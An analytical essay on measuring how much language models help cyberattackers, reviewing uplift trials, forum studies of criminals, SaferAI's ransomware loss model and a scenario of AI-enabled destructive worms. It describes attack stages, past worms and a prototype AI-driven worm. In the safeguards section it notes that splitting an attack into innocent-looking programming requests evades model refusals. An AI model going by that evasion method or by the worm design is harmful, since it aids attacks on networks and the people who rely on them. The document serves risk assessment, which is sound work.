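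With the model, novices understood the program at a rate about 98% higher, which brought them level with the experts. The experts gained almost nothing, and the model's output sometimes misled them about where the vulnerabilities were. This is good evidence that a model can replace some expertise, but only for one part of the job. Participants couldn't run the code they read and didn't have to produce a working exploit. Most of them also already used language models for this work, so a complete beginner might have gained less.

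A much larger comparison by Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, seems to point the other way. It compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that experienced teams became much more productive with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. But the advantage depends on the measure. Hack The Box reports in its briefing that among the top 5% of teams, those with AI solved 1.69 times as many challenges as those without, a smaller advantage than among other teams, but worked three to four times faster. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

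Hack The Box didn't assign teams at random, so those that entered the contest with an AI agent may differ from the others in experience, budget or enthusiasm, and any of these differences could make either group do better. The randomised studies deserve more weight. Both suggest that novices gain more, although RAND's evidence for this is weak.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating hacking skill and skill at using AI as one thing. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis et al., 2026) followed 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, through a 24-hour contest with an AI assistant. Among those who knew little about such contests but had used AI a lot for security problems, 64% got intermediate or high scores. Among those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved one challenge or none. Nobody was assigned to work without AI, so the study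 doesn't measure uplift. The groups were also small, and participants rated their own expertise. But the results suggest that a hacking novice who is experienced with AI gets much more out of a model than one who isn't.

None of these studies included professional criminals or state hacking teams. For attackers at that level, the risk models have to rely on experts' estimates of uplift.

### What a model's solo score says about uplift

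It is tempting to read a test like ExploitGym as a limit on uplift. If the model solves 40% of the tasks by itself, then surely a person with the model can solve at least 40%, or perhaps at most 40%. Both are wrong, as these invented figures for a test with 100 tasks show:

| Attacker | Tasks solved without the model | Tasks solved with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Novice who asks a chatbot for advice | 2 | 12 | 10 |
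| Novice who can set up an agent | 2 | 40 | 38 |

An expert working with a model solves more tasks than the model does alone, because the expert adds their own knowledge. A novice using a chatbot solves fewer than the model alone, because the novice does part of the work without understanding the advice. Uplift also depends on how many tasks the attacker can solve without the model, which the model's score when working alone doesn't measure.

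Tang and colleagues ran agents on the same 17 challenges that human teams faced in a contest, using the same Claude models that the participants could talk to. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, for less than $100. That would have put it in second place among the human teams. The participants most often pasted in the whole challenge with a request like "solve this". When they got stuck, the weaker ones tended to repeat the request or follow a bad idea for a long time. The agents also had better access to tools than the chat assistant did, so poor prompting doesn't explain the whole gap.

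However, one human team beat every agent, and people solved more of the reverse engineering challenges than the agents did on average. Strong players also told the assistant things it couldn't have known. For example, one team noticed that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* criticises early evaluations for an "autonomy-first bias", a focus on whether a model could carry out a whole attack without help. A model that fails at this may still make the hardest step easy enough for people to attack many more targets. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described people working with AI as the dominant pattern in cyber operations.

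As agents improve, novices have less to do and fewer chances to make mistakes, so the solo score better predicts what they can achieve. RAND's second study is an example, if its conclusion about novices is right. The score remains a poor guide to what experts can do with the model.

### From the laboratory to real attackers

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that researchers too readily treat success on a test as evidence of danger. Besides a model's ability, a risk assessment has to consider whether attackers would adopt the model and how much harm they would do with it. They illustrate this with 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask an assistant. GPT-4 answered 99% of them and got 52% right, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 93% and got 55% right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate, because the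 help sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill but didn't let anyone attack on a much larger scale.

Those models are now very old, and the authors warned that automation or a more accurate open-weight model could change their conclusion. They also consider the objection that wide testing gives an early warning, since nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous. They accept that their framework is incomplete, but reply that researchers have limited time and so need some way to choose what to test. Both points seem right. A test can give a useful warning without measuring uplift, and an uplift result carries over to real attacks only if several further things are true.

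A model that writes exploits adds much to the risk only if exploit writing is what limits attackers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's best example comes from phishing, where attackers trick people with fake messages. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write convincing emails. Another organisation's count dropped suddenly that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave out free domain names. Apparently scammers had been limited more by the supply of web addresses than by their ability to write convincing messages.

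*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) finds something similar for ordinary cybercrime, based on discussions on cybercrime forums. Most of the criminals there rely on ready-made code. The limits on their businesses are administration, customers and getting the money out, and a model that writes exploits doesn't help much with these. But we can learn little from this about an attacker who wants to get into fully patched systems, because a new exploit may be the only thing that attacker lacks.

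**The comparison group needs realistic tools.** Lukošiūtė and Swanda want tests to compare a model with what attackers can do without AI and with the tools they already use. Low-skilled attackers often use scripts that somebody else wrote. If the control group in a trial has to write an exploit from scratch when a real attacker would download one, the trial exaggerates how much the model adds. The error is largest for old and famous flaws. If a vendor patched a flaw only yesterday, there may be no script to download, so a model that can write one adds much more.

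**Participants have to resemble attackers.** Students and volunteers may be less motivated than criminals, and they stop when the session ends, but they may also be more capable. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* reports Collier's finding that most of the forum members experimenting with AI lacked the basic technical skills to use it effectively for cybercrime. Experienced members said the same on the forums, explaining that without some knowledge of programming, you can't tell which part of the model's code is broken or how to ask for a fix.

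The best available evidence on what low-level criminals do with AI is a study by Hughes and colleagues, who found no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve an attack payload. They searched a database of roughly 100 million posts for AI-related words, which left 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 of these threads closely, and one of the researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions. The University of Edinburgh's description of the study as an analysis of 100 million posts therefore overstates how much they analysed.

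The obvious weakness of the forum data is that it leaves out states and closed criminal groups, and people with a valuable exploit have good reasons not to discuss it on a forum anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues reply that if the tools worked well, somebody would be selling them or writing guides, as happened with earlier criminal services. That argument is reasonable for mass-market tools but weak for a small group that has found a zero-day, since selling the method would spoil it.

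The study could also have missed the recent jump in models' ability. At the same event where Collier presented the findings, AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, described a model that had carried out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a skilled professional about 20 hours. If an agent can do that, it matters much less whether its user can program. But Hughes and colleagues extended their data to July 2026 and found that many forum members had started using Claude for coding, mostly for general programming, and that beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. So the skill barrier seems to have remained for at least a few months after the first agents that could solve RAND's challenges appeared.

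**Attackers must be able to get the model.** In May, neither a novice nor a criminal group could sign up for Mythos Preview. Publicly sold models have safeguards, and Hughes and colleagues found that ways around them had become hard to find and often stopped working within days. Models that criminals could run on their own machines were slower and much less useful. According to Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index*, every US frontier model provider the consultancy tested was restricting autonomous attacks by October. A novice who tried to repeat RAND's experiment on somebody else's server today might therefore get a refusal.

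Safeguards work less well against small requests that look innocent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 93% of the time when Lukošiūtė and Swanda worded their questions neutrally, and 64% of the time when they stated the malicious purpose openly. Someone who knows how to divide an attack into ordinary programming tasks can avoid many refusals, so safeguards probably reduce uplift more for novices than for experts.

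### Choosing the baseline

Even in a perfect trial, the measured uplift depends on what the control group has. Suppose a company had released a new agent in the summer of 2026 that, like Claude Code, could solve all of RAND's harder attack chains. Compared with no AI, it would raise a novice's chance of finishing a chain from almost nothing to almost certainty, assuming the novice could run the agent. The uplift would be just as large compared with the chatbots of a year earlier, but zero compared with Claude Code, which was already on sale.

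ExploitGym shows the same effect with less extreme numbers. Of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits, at least 142 would have been new to someone who already had Claude Opus 4.6, but only 66 to someone who already had GPT-5.5. (These are gains in what the models can do by themselves, with their safeguards off.)

Last year's AI is a particularly unstable baseline because models are improving quickly. AISI measures progress by the length of the security tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long the tasks take a human. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate had been 8 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7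 months since 2024 from another group, Lyptus Research. At rates of 4.7 to 5.7 months, the tasks get four to six times longer in a year, so if a trial takes a year to run and publish, the AI its control group used will be well out of date.

For a release decision, the baseline should be the best help attackers can already get, including from open-weight models and from models whose safeguards they can get around. A public model that refuses most attack requests raises this baseline by less than its test score suggests. A baseline of people working without AI will become harder to measure, since fewer and fewer programmers work that way.

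When each model is compared only to its predecessors, small increases can add up unnoticed. Suppose a company regards an uplift of 5 percentage points as too much, and five successive models each raise novices' success rate by 4 points over the one before. Every model passes, but the success rate rises by 20 points in total. If the models come from different companies, each company can truthfully say that it contributed only a small part. Also measuring every new model against a fixed older one would at least show the total increase.

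## How is a test score turned into an estimate of yearly losses?

SaferAI published the most detailed attempt so far in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks. Each takes a language model's benchmark scores as input and gives an expected loss in dollars per year. The method has six steps:

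1. Choose a set of attack scenarios to stand for the whole range of attacks.
2. Split each scenario into factors, such as the number of attackers.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, meaning things one can measure, such as benchmark scores, from which to infer how AI changes the factors.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at each level of the indicator.
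6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for every uncertain factor many times over.

### The nine scenarios

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that have been common and that AI seemed likely to help with, and dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.

| | Scenario | Attacker | How the attacker gets in |
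|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Redirecting a firm's invoice payments | OC1 | Phishing emails |
| 2 | Stealing data for extortion | OC2 | Passwords bought from other criminals |
| 3 | Stealing logins to sell | OC2 | Phishing emails that install malware |
| 4 | Knocking a service offline | OC3 | Doesn't need to (floods it with traffic) |
| 5 | Ransomware, small or medium firm | OC3 | Exploit against a public-facing application |
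| 6 | Ransomware, large firm | OC3 | Exploit against a public-facing application |
| 7 | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | OC4 | Zero-day in remote-access equipment |
| 8 | Sabotage of a very large electricity company | OC4 | Zero-day in remote-access equipment |
| 9 | Espionage against a weapons maker | OC5 | Malware that keeps rewriting itself |

Only four of the nine start with a software exploit. In the other five, a model's skill at writing exploits matters only for later steps of the attack, if at all.

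The nine results cover only part of cybercrime, so their sum isn't a figure for all of it. Murray and colleagues often had to define a scenario narrowly to estimate it, and they say that covering much more of the total would take many more risk models. A company deciding whether to release a language model would presumably want the total.

### A baseline for ransomware

The paper prints one baseline in full, with the reasoning behind each number, for scenario 5, ransomware attacks on small and medium firms. The attackers are criminal groups of about ten people who get their ransomware from a larger criminal organisation in return for a share of the takings. They break in through a known flaw that the victim hasn't patched, copy the victim's files, encrypt the originals and demand money. The victims have 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

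The formula is the one for risk given earlier, with the frequency of attacks split in two:

yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

An "attacker" here is a whole group. To count the groups, Murray and colleagues guess that there are 700 ransomware groups worldwide and assume that about 200 have the right size and skill. They then assume that 40% of those 200 target firms of this size, that 40% of those targeting such firms both steal and encrypt files, and that 29% of the groups that do both get in through an exploit. That gives 200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29, or about 9, which they round to 10.

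Some of these percentages are very uncertain. Other sources they cite found that attackers stole data in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Not all of those cases also involved encryption, but replacing the second 40% with 83% would double both the number of groups and the yearly loss.

*Estimating the Risk from Language Models That Write Software Exploits* assumes that a group makes 200 attempts a year, a figure chosen after estimating the number in three ways. The first estimate is based on the group's labour. An average attempt takes one person four or five days, because half of all attempts fail within about a day. Allowing for the difficulty of coordinating ten people, this gives a limit of 150 attempts a year. Working backwards from known successful attacks gives 350, and working backwards from the income a group would need to stay motivated gives 400. These two higher figures assume that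 about 10% of attempts succeed, but the finished baseline has a success rate of 6.4%. At that rate they would be about 550 and 625, so 200 may well be too low.

A successful attack costs the victim $815,000 on average. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this. The other $165,000 is ransom, assuming that about 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The recovery cost comes from a survey of firms about their most significant ransomware attack, so it is probably too high for a typical attack.

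With a 6.4% chance of success, the baseline is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues check this estimate against known ransom payments. Each group would collect about $2.1 million a year. If every ransomware criminal earned at the same rate, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, puts the total paid in 2024 at $813 million. The two totals are quite close, given that the estimate rests on a chain of guesses. But the comparison doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up four fifths of the estimated damage.

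### Success as a chain of steps

Murray and colleagues get the 6.4% by breaking the attack into steps. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 goals, called tactics, and keep only those where failure would ruin the whole attack. In the ransomware scenario, nine tactics have a real chance of failing: getting in (60% succeed), running code on the victim's machine (50%), gaining administrator rights (70%), mapping the network (85%), spreading to other machines (65%), gathering files (90%), staying in contact with the malware (90%), copying the files out (85%) and encrypting them (80%).

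0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

Scouting for victims and preparing tools are assumed to succeed, because a group that failed at either would never start the attack. Evading defences isn't a separate step, since the estimates for the other steps already allow for it.

Each percentage is the chance that a step succeeds if the attack has got that far, so the percentages can be multiplied even though the steps aren't independent. For example, a group with administrator rights will find it easier to spread, and the 65% for spreading assumes that the group has them.

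Small improvements compound quickly in a chain like this. If a model made five of the nine steps 10% more likely to succeed in relative terms, the whole attack would be 61% more likely to succeed. But perfecting any one step has a limited effect. An attacker who always got in would succeed 10.7% of the time instead of 6.4%.

The chain also treats each step as either a complete success or a complete failure. If a group fails to copy a firm's files but still encrypts them, the model counts the attack as failed and records no damage, even though the firm would still have to recover its systems. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out partial success.

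Each scenario is drawn as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it influences. The benchmark scores are at the top, with arrows to the steps of the attack, the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Setting a score changes the probabilities of everything below it. The network captures how a better model can make several steps easier at once, because those steps share a benchmark.

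The network can also combine the probabilities of alternative methods. If an attacker can try two independent ways of completing a step, with 40% and 50% chances of succeeding, the chance that at least one works is 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 70%.

The network has no arrow from profit back to the number of attackers. If AI made ransomware twice as lucrative, more criminals would presumably take it up, but the network would include them only if the experts had already allowed for this. It also holds defences fixed. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers tend to adopt new tools faster than defenders do. That is plausible for a small firm over a year or so, but less plausible over a longer period.

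### From a score to a rung on a ladder

The indicators are two older tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking contests, in areas such as cryptography and web security. BountyBench uses real flaws that companies paid rewards for. Murray and colleagues use its hardest version, in which the model has to find the flaw itself.

They chose these two from more than twenty tests, partly because no model had come close to solving every task in them and partly because the tasks can be ranked by difficulty. The ranking matters because the network's input is the hardest task the model can solve, not a percentage. The network assumes that the model can solve every easier task too.

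Cybench's tasks are ordered by difficulty, based on how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 20 of them, so Murray and colleagues treat it as able to solve the 20 easiest. BountyBench's tasks have no such order, so Murray and colleagues had a language model rank 47 of them in four different ways, merged the rankings and asked a human expert to check part of the result.

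A BountyBench example shows how rough this conversion is. The best system identified, an OpenAI agent, had solved five tasks, which ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in order of difficulty. These positions add up to 113. The positions from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would take the sum past 113, so the network treats the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The agent had solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones. Real models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, and the published approach has no way to represent a model that solves harder tasks but fails easier ones.

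### The question put to experts

No data connect a BountyBench task to a criminal group's success rate, so this part relies on expert judgement. For each factor, an expert sees the baseline value and a task, then estimates what the value would be if attackers had unrestricted use of a model that could solve that task and all easier ones. The expert gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and states how confident they are that the true value lies in that range.

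Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited made these estimates for the ransomware scenario. In this Delphi study, they answered separately, discussed their differences in an online workshop and then answered again. Each expert made 50 estimates per round, covering five tasks for each of ten factors. To save effort, Murray and colleagues didn't ask about the four steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

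For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 told to answer as, for example, a malware analyst or a network defender. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, where the human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones did.

The full published figures for the ransomware scenario come from the simulated experts. The next table gives the most likely value of each factor. "Late-2025 AI" means a model with the two scores above, and "saturated" means a model that can do essentially everything in both tests.

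| Factor | Benchmark | No AI | Late-2025 AI | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | BountyBench | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | BountyBench | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | BountyBench | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running code | BountyBench | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | BountyBench | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading through the network | Cybench | 65% | 70% | 71% |
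| Encrypting files | Cybench | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim pays | Cybench | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | Cybench | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | Cybench | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

BountyBench is a fairly natural choice for the steps it covers. Its tasks involve attacking real applications, some of them internet-facing, and the attackers in this scenario get in through such applications. Murray and colleagues also link the number of attackers and attempts to BountyBench because they expect both to depend on how hard the early steps are.

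The case for Cybench is weaker. A few of its tasks involve several servers, which is something like spreading through a network. Its cryptography puzzles relate to encryption, ransom and recovery because better encryption might make a victim's files harder to recover. But the groups in this scenario get their encryption software from a larger criminal organisation, so their own skill at cryptography probably wouldn't make much difference.

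The human experts differed in their reasoning as well as their numbers. When estimating how many groups there would be, some argued that the main barrier to joining the ransomware business isn't technical. For example, LockBit, once the largest ransomware organisation, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to do without such an organisation and reuse old ransomware whose code is public, though victims may not take threats from an unknown group seriously.

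Experts who expected each group to make more attacks said that finding flaws and writing exploits takes up most of a group's time, and that AI could cut this drastically. The sceptics replied that more attacks bring more attention from the police. The paper's own baseline supports neither side entirely. In it, the time-consuming work is picking victims, moving through the network by hand, deploying the ransomware and negotiating, while groups can mostly download or buy exploits. If that is right, a model that only writes exploits would save this kind of group less time than some of the experts assumed.

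### What the three loss figures mean

To combine the estimates, Murray and colleagues turn each expert's range into a probability distribution. In each round, a simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. After 100,000 rounds, the results form a distribution of yearly losses. Mixing experts within a round would hide any tendency for someone who is pessimistic about one factor to be pessimistic about the others.

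For the ransomware scenario, with simulated experts, the results are:

| | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-2025 AI | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The middle column is the mode, the peak of the distribution. The average must be higher, because a small share of very large results pulls it up. Murray and colleagues' distribution describes uncertainty about the expected yearly loss, so the 95th percentile means that a twentieth of the simulated estimates of that loss were above $1.75 billion. It doesn't mean that losses will reach that level in one year out of twenty. Losses in any actual year would vary further around the true expected loss.

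With late-2025 AI, the top of the range of estimated yearly losses is about 200 times the bottom. Most of this spread comes from multiplying many uncertain factors together. For example, the top of the simulated experts' range for the number of attempts is only about eight times the bottom.

The difference between the $103 million in this table and the $102 million baseline doesn't measure how much AI adds to losses, because the two numbers are calculated differently. The baseline multiplies the most likely value of each factor. The $103 million is the most likely value of the product, which can be far lower when the distributions are skewed. For example, with late-2025 AI, multiplying the most likely values of the nine steps gives a chance of success of about 11%, but the simulated distribution peaks at 1.6%.

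The baseline multiplies the most likely values, so for a fair comparison we can do the same for each level of AI. This gives losses of about $260 million a year with late-2025 AI and $590 million at saturation, or roughly two and a half and six times the baseline. These figures are rough, and they reflect oddities in the simulated experts' estimates, such as victims being slightly less likely to pay when the attacker had a saturated model than when it had a weaker one. But the estimates still imply a considerable increase, which is hard to see from the published table alone.

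### Results across the scenarios

Murray and colleagues measure uplift as the average loss with AI divided by the average loss without it, rather than as a difference in success rates. By this measure, late-2025 AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The risk rose most for invoice fraud by hobbyists, because the simulated experts rated models as already good at writing personal emails and researching victims.

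In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts' stated reason was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. That is possible, but attackers could stop using a tool that made them worse. Murray and colleagues also point out that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and cutting off the high end of a skewed range lowers its average even if nobody expects AI to reduce the harm. This second reason seems to me more a technical flaw in the estimates than a finding.

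Murray and colleagues calculate each factor's share of the increase by comparing the logarithms of the increases, so that the shares of factors that multiply each other add up to 100%. If AI doubled the number of attackers and raised the damage per attack by half, for instance, the first change would account for 63% of the increase and the second for 37%. The most important of the four main factors differs between scenarios, and a factor that accounts for most of the increase in one often hardly matters in another. Only the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because in the simulated experts' estimates, infrastructure and the fear of arrest would limit it.

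The results also showed no consistent pattern by type of attacker, so they don't support a general claim that AI mostly helps beginners or mostly helps experts. They didn't clearly show criminals moving to bigger victims either. The number of groups attacking small firms rose, while the number attacking large firms barely changed.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They think the models can help with comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first, and that publishing specific figures lets other experts say exactly which ones they disagree with. Anyone who doubts the 40% or the 200 attempts can indeed change it and see how the estimate changes, which isn't possible with a statement that a model "significantly" increases risk. Comparisons are safer than totals, but the espionage result shows that even the direction of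 a change can depend on how an expert drew a range.

### Two benchmarks for ten factors

The most serious objection to the method is that the two tests provide little information about several of the things they are supposed to predict. For example, a model's skill at contest puzzles is very weak evidence of whether a firm will pay a ransom. Some of the human experts raised this objection to particular steps, and Murray and colleagues concede that neither test suits ransom negotiation or spreading through a network.

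They reply that trials with real attackers would give better evidence, but are expensive, impossible to run with state hackers, and limited to existing models. An expert, by contrast, can say what would follow if a future model solved the hardest task in a test. They add that other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, also rely on expert judgement where data are missing.

This is a good defence of asking experts, but it doesn't explain why they should base their answers on cryptography puzzles. A badly chosen test probably makes the estimates respond too little to changes in what models can do. Experts who see no connection between a task and a factor will barely change their estimate of that factor, as the simulated experts did for ransom payments. If a new model were much better at persuading victims to pay, these indicators wouldn't show it.

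This problem has already arisen with a later model, Mythos Preview. It solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic tested, according to *Section 3: Cyber*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for the model. Entering this result moves the bottom half of the factor table to its last column. If the BountyBench score stays the same, the product of the most likely values rises by only about 7%. The Cybench result would therefore hardly change the estimate for a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell openly, and any stronger model would get the same top score.

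SaferAI is working on adding other evidence, including records of real incidents and results from tests in which a model attacks a whole simulated network. These tests would be a much better guide to the middle steps of an attack, such as spreading from machine to machine, but they may not stay useful for long. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a Claude model has already completed every simulation that AISI had set.

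A simpler approach would be to describe a new model to experts in detail and ask them to estimate the yearly loss directly. They could then allow for things the network leaves out, such as defenders reacting to a wave of attacks. But each expert might imagine a different kind of attack, and a single total wouldn't show where they disagree. SaferAI hasn't compared the two approaches on the same scenario. The comparison seems well worth making, since a large gap between the answers would suggest that the network is missing something important.

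### Where an exploit score would enter

If ExploitGym or ExploitBench replaced BountyBench as an indicator in the ransomware scenario, a better score would be directly relevant to breaking in and gaining administrator rights. It might also be relevant to spreading through the network, which attackers sometimes do with exploits but more often with stolen passwords. It would have no obvious relevance to gathering files, copying them out, whether the victim pays or how much recovery costs.

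This limits how much a model's skill at exploits can increase losses through getting in and gaining administrator rights. Even if both steps always worked, the chance of success would rise from 6.4% to about 15%, and the yearly loss from $102 million to about $244 million, if nothing else changed.

The number of attackers and attempts has no such limit. If good exploits attracted 30 more groups like the original ten, the loss would quadruple even if every group succeeded as rarely as before. Most of the potential for very large losses therefore comes from the factors that a test of exploit writing provides the least information about.

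Like most of the forum criminals in Hughes and colleagues' study, these groups can use ready-made code, and criminal forums often have an exploit within a week of the patch. But Murray and colleagues cite a 2023 count by the security company Qualys in which more than 7,000 vulnerabilities had a proof of concept and only 206 had a polished, weaponised exploit. A model that could turn thousands of these proofs of concept into weaponised exploits would give attackers many more ways in. In the formula, this would probably raise the chance of getting in more than it would raise the number of attempts, because the baseline assumes that groups are short of labour, not vulnerable firms.

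Using such a test would also bring back the problem of ranking tasks by difficulty. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview each solved many tasks that the other didn't, so no single ranking fits both. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who point out that the two models perform about equally on a range of cyber benchmarks. If a chosen indicator put them at the same level, the network would give them the same yearly loss. The network assumes that attackers have full use of the model, so its estimate wouldn't change because one was on public sale and the other wasn't. Murray and colleagues suggested adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but left it out because determined attackers could still get around most safeguards.

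An exploit score would be more informative about the two sabotage scenarios, where the attacker needs a zero-day to get in. The simulated experts thought late-2025 AI couldn't yet help much with sophisticated exploits against a very large electricity company, but a model that had saturated the tests probably could.

The method adjusts a baseline of attacks that already happen. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. Nobody is known to do this now, so the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. An estimate of the risk from people who gain an entirely new ability has to start from how many of them there are and how many would use it.

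## What would it cost the world if many more people could write the most powerful exploits?

Halstead and Righetti try to estimate the risk from people who gain an entirely new ability. They ask who would launch a particular kind of attack if they could, and then what happens when a language model lets them do it.

The attack is a data-damaging worm, which wipes, encrypts or corrupts files on many machines. They picked it partly because two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, may have been the most costly cyberattacks ever. They also think the main obstacle to people releasing more of these worms is the lack of one fairly narrow skill.

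### Elite exploits and a hypothetical test result

Halstead and Righetti call the most powerful exploits elite exploits. An elite exploit infects a machine without its user doing anything, runs the attacker's code remotely, gains at least administrator rights and works on more than 10 million systems. All four features help a worm. If nobody has to click on anything, the worm can spread as fast as the network allows, and with administrator rights it can destroy backups as well as documents. EternalBlue had all four, and about 400 million computers were vulnerable to it before Microsoft's patch. Defences have improved since then, so an attacker today would probably need a chain of three or four exploits to get the same result.

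Halstead and Righetti suppose that a study of people using AI has found what they call Elite Exploit Uplift, meaning that with access to the best models, 25% of lone professional hackers (OC2) can find the necessary vulnerabilities and write elite exploits in three months of full-time work. They then estimate how much more damage worms would do if this were true. This avoids having to guess how a score on a benchmark such as ExploitGym carries over to real people, but a developer has to find out separately whether its model meets the condition.

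The change would be enormous. There are perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 hackers at this level, so a quarter of them, or 2,500 to 25,000 people, would be able to write elite exploits. Halstead and Righetti used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort Google's list of zero-days that attackers have used since 2020. They judged about nine of the 287 entries to be elite exploits, and the attackers behind them were states or companies that sell spyware to states. The true number must be higher, because some exploits stay secret for years, but there is no sign of hobbyists or lone professionals writing them.

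### Is the exploit really the bottleneck?

The main evidence is what happened after EternalBlue and the NSA's other elite exploits leaked on 14 April 2017. North Korea released WannaCry 28 days later, and Russia released NotPetya 74 days after the leak. They are the only two from after 2008 on the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of 17 major worms since 1998.

Worms were much more common from 1998 to 2005, when individual hackers released them regularly. One of these, ILOVEYOU, reached about 50 million machines. Most of the early worms spread by email, and this kind largely disappeared after Microsoft and other companies introduced spam filters and regular updates. Major worms came back only when powerful exploits became free to download.

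The history of WannaCry also supports this. Security researchers found an early version in February 2017, two months before the leak, and it had no means of spreading. North Korea apparently had the ransomware before it had the exploit.

The evidence on labour is weaker. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, which is about 12 to 60 person-months if one to five people worked on it. Halstead and Righetti, who also guessed the team size, estimate that the rest of WannaCry took 3 to 25 person-months. The exploit was probably harder to make, but the two ranges overlap.

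Doing serious damage also seems to require more than an exploit. After the leak, anybody could download EternalBlue, but only states used it to build worms that did serious damage. An unknown developer released EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the NSA's tools but had no destructive payload, and withdrew it within weeks. Even the North Korean hackers made serious mistakes in WannaCry. The rest of the worm was evidently too hard for most people to build in the few months before most computers had the patch.

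Russia may not have needed the leak. Halstead and Righetti think it could probably write elite exploits already but was saving them for spying, since a worm reveals its exploit to everyone. Russia lost nothing by using up the leaked ones. On this account, Russia had held back because it didn't want to waste good exploits, and a language model would change that by making them plentiful.

NotPetya, the more costly of the two, also relied only partly on elite exploits. It entered companies through Ukrainian accounting software that Russian hackers had tampered with. Once inside, it spread to unpatched machines with the NSA's exploits and to patched ones with passwords it collected from infected machines. Some of the damage would therefore have happened without the leak, but it is hard to know how much.

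A future worm might not need elite exploits. It could combine many weaker exploits, rely on the victim clicking on something, or use AI to change its own code as it spreads. Halstead and Righetti mention these possibilities but leave them out of their estimate.

A team led by Nicolas Papernot at the University of Toronto has since built a prototype AI-driven worm, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The worm runs an open-weight language model on machines it has already infected and uses the model to plan an attack on each new target, rather than carrying a fixed list of exploits. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reports that in 15 week-long trials it spread to an average of 20.4 machines in a network of 33. It used only known flaws and configuration mistakes. For three flaws disclosed after the model's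 training, it read the public security advisories and wrote its own exploits.

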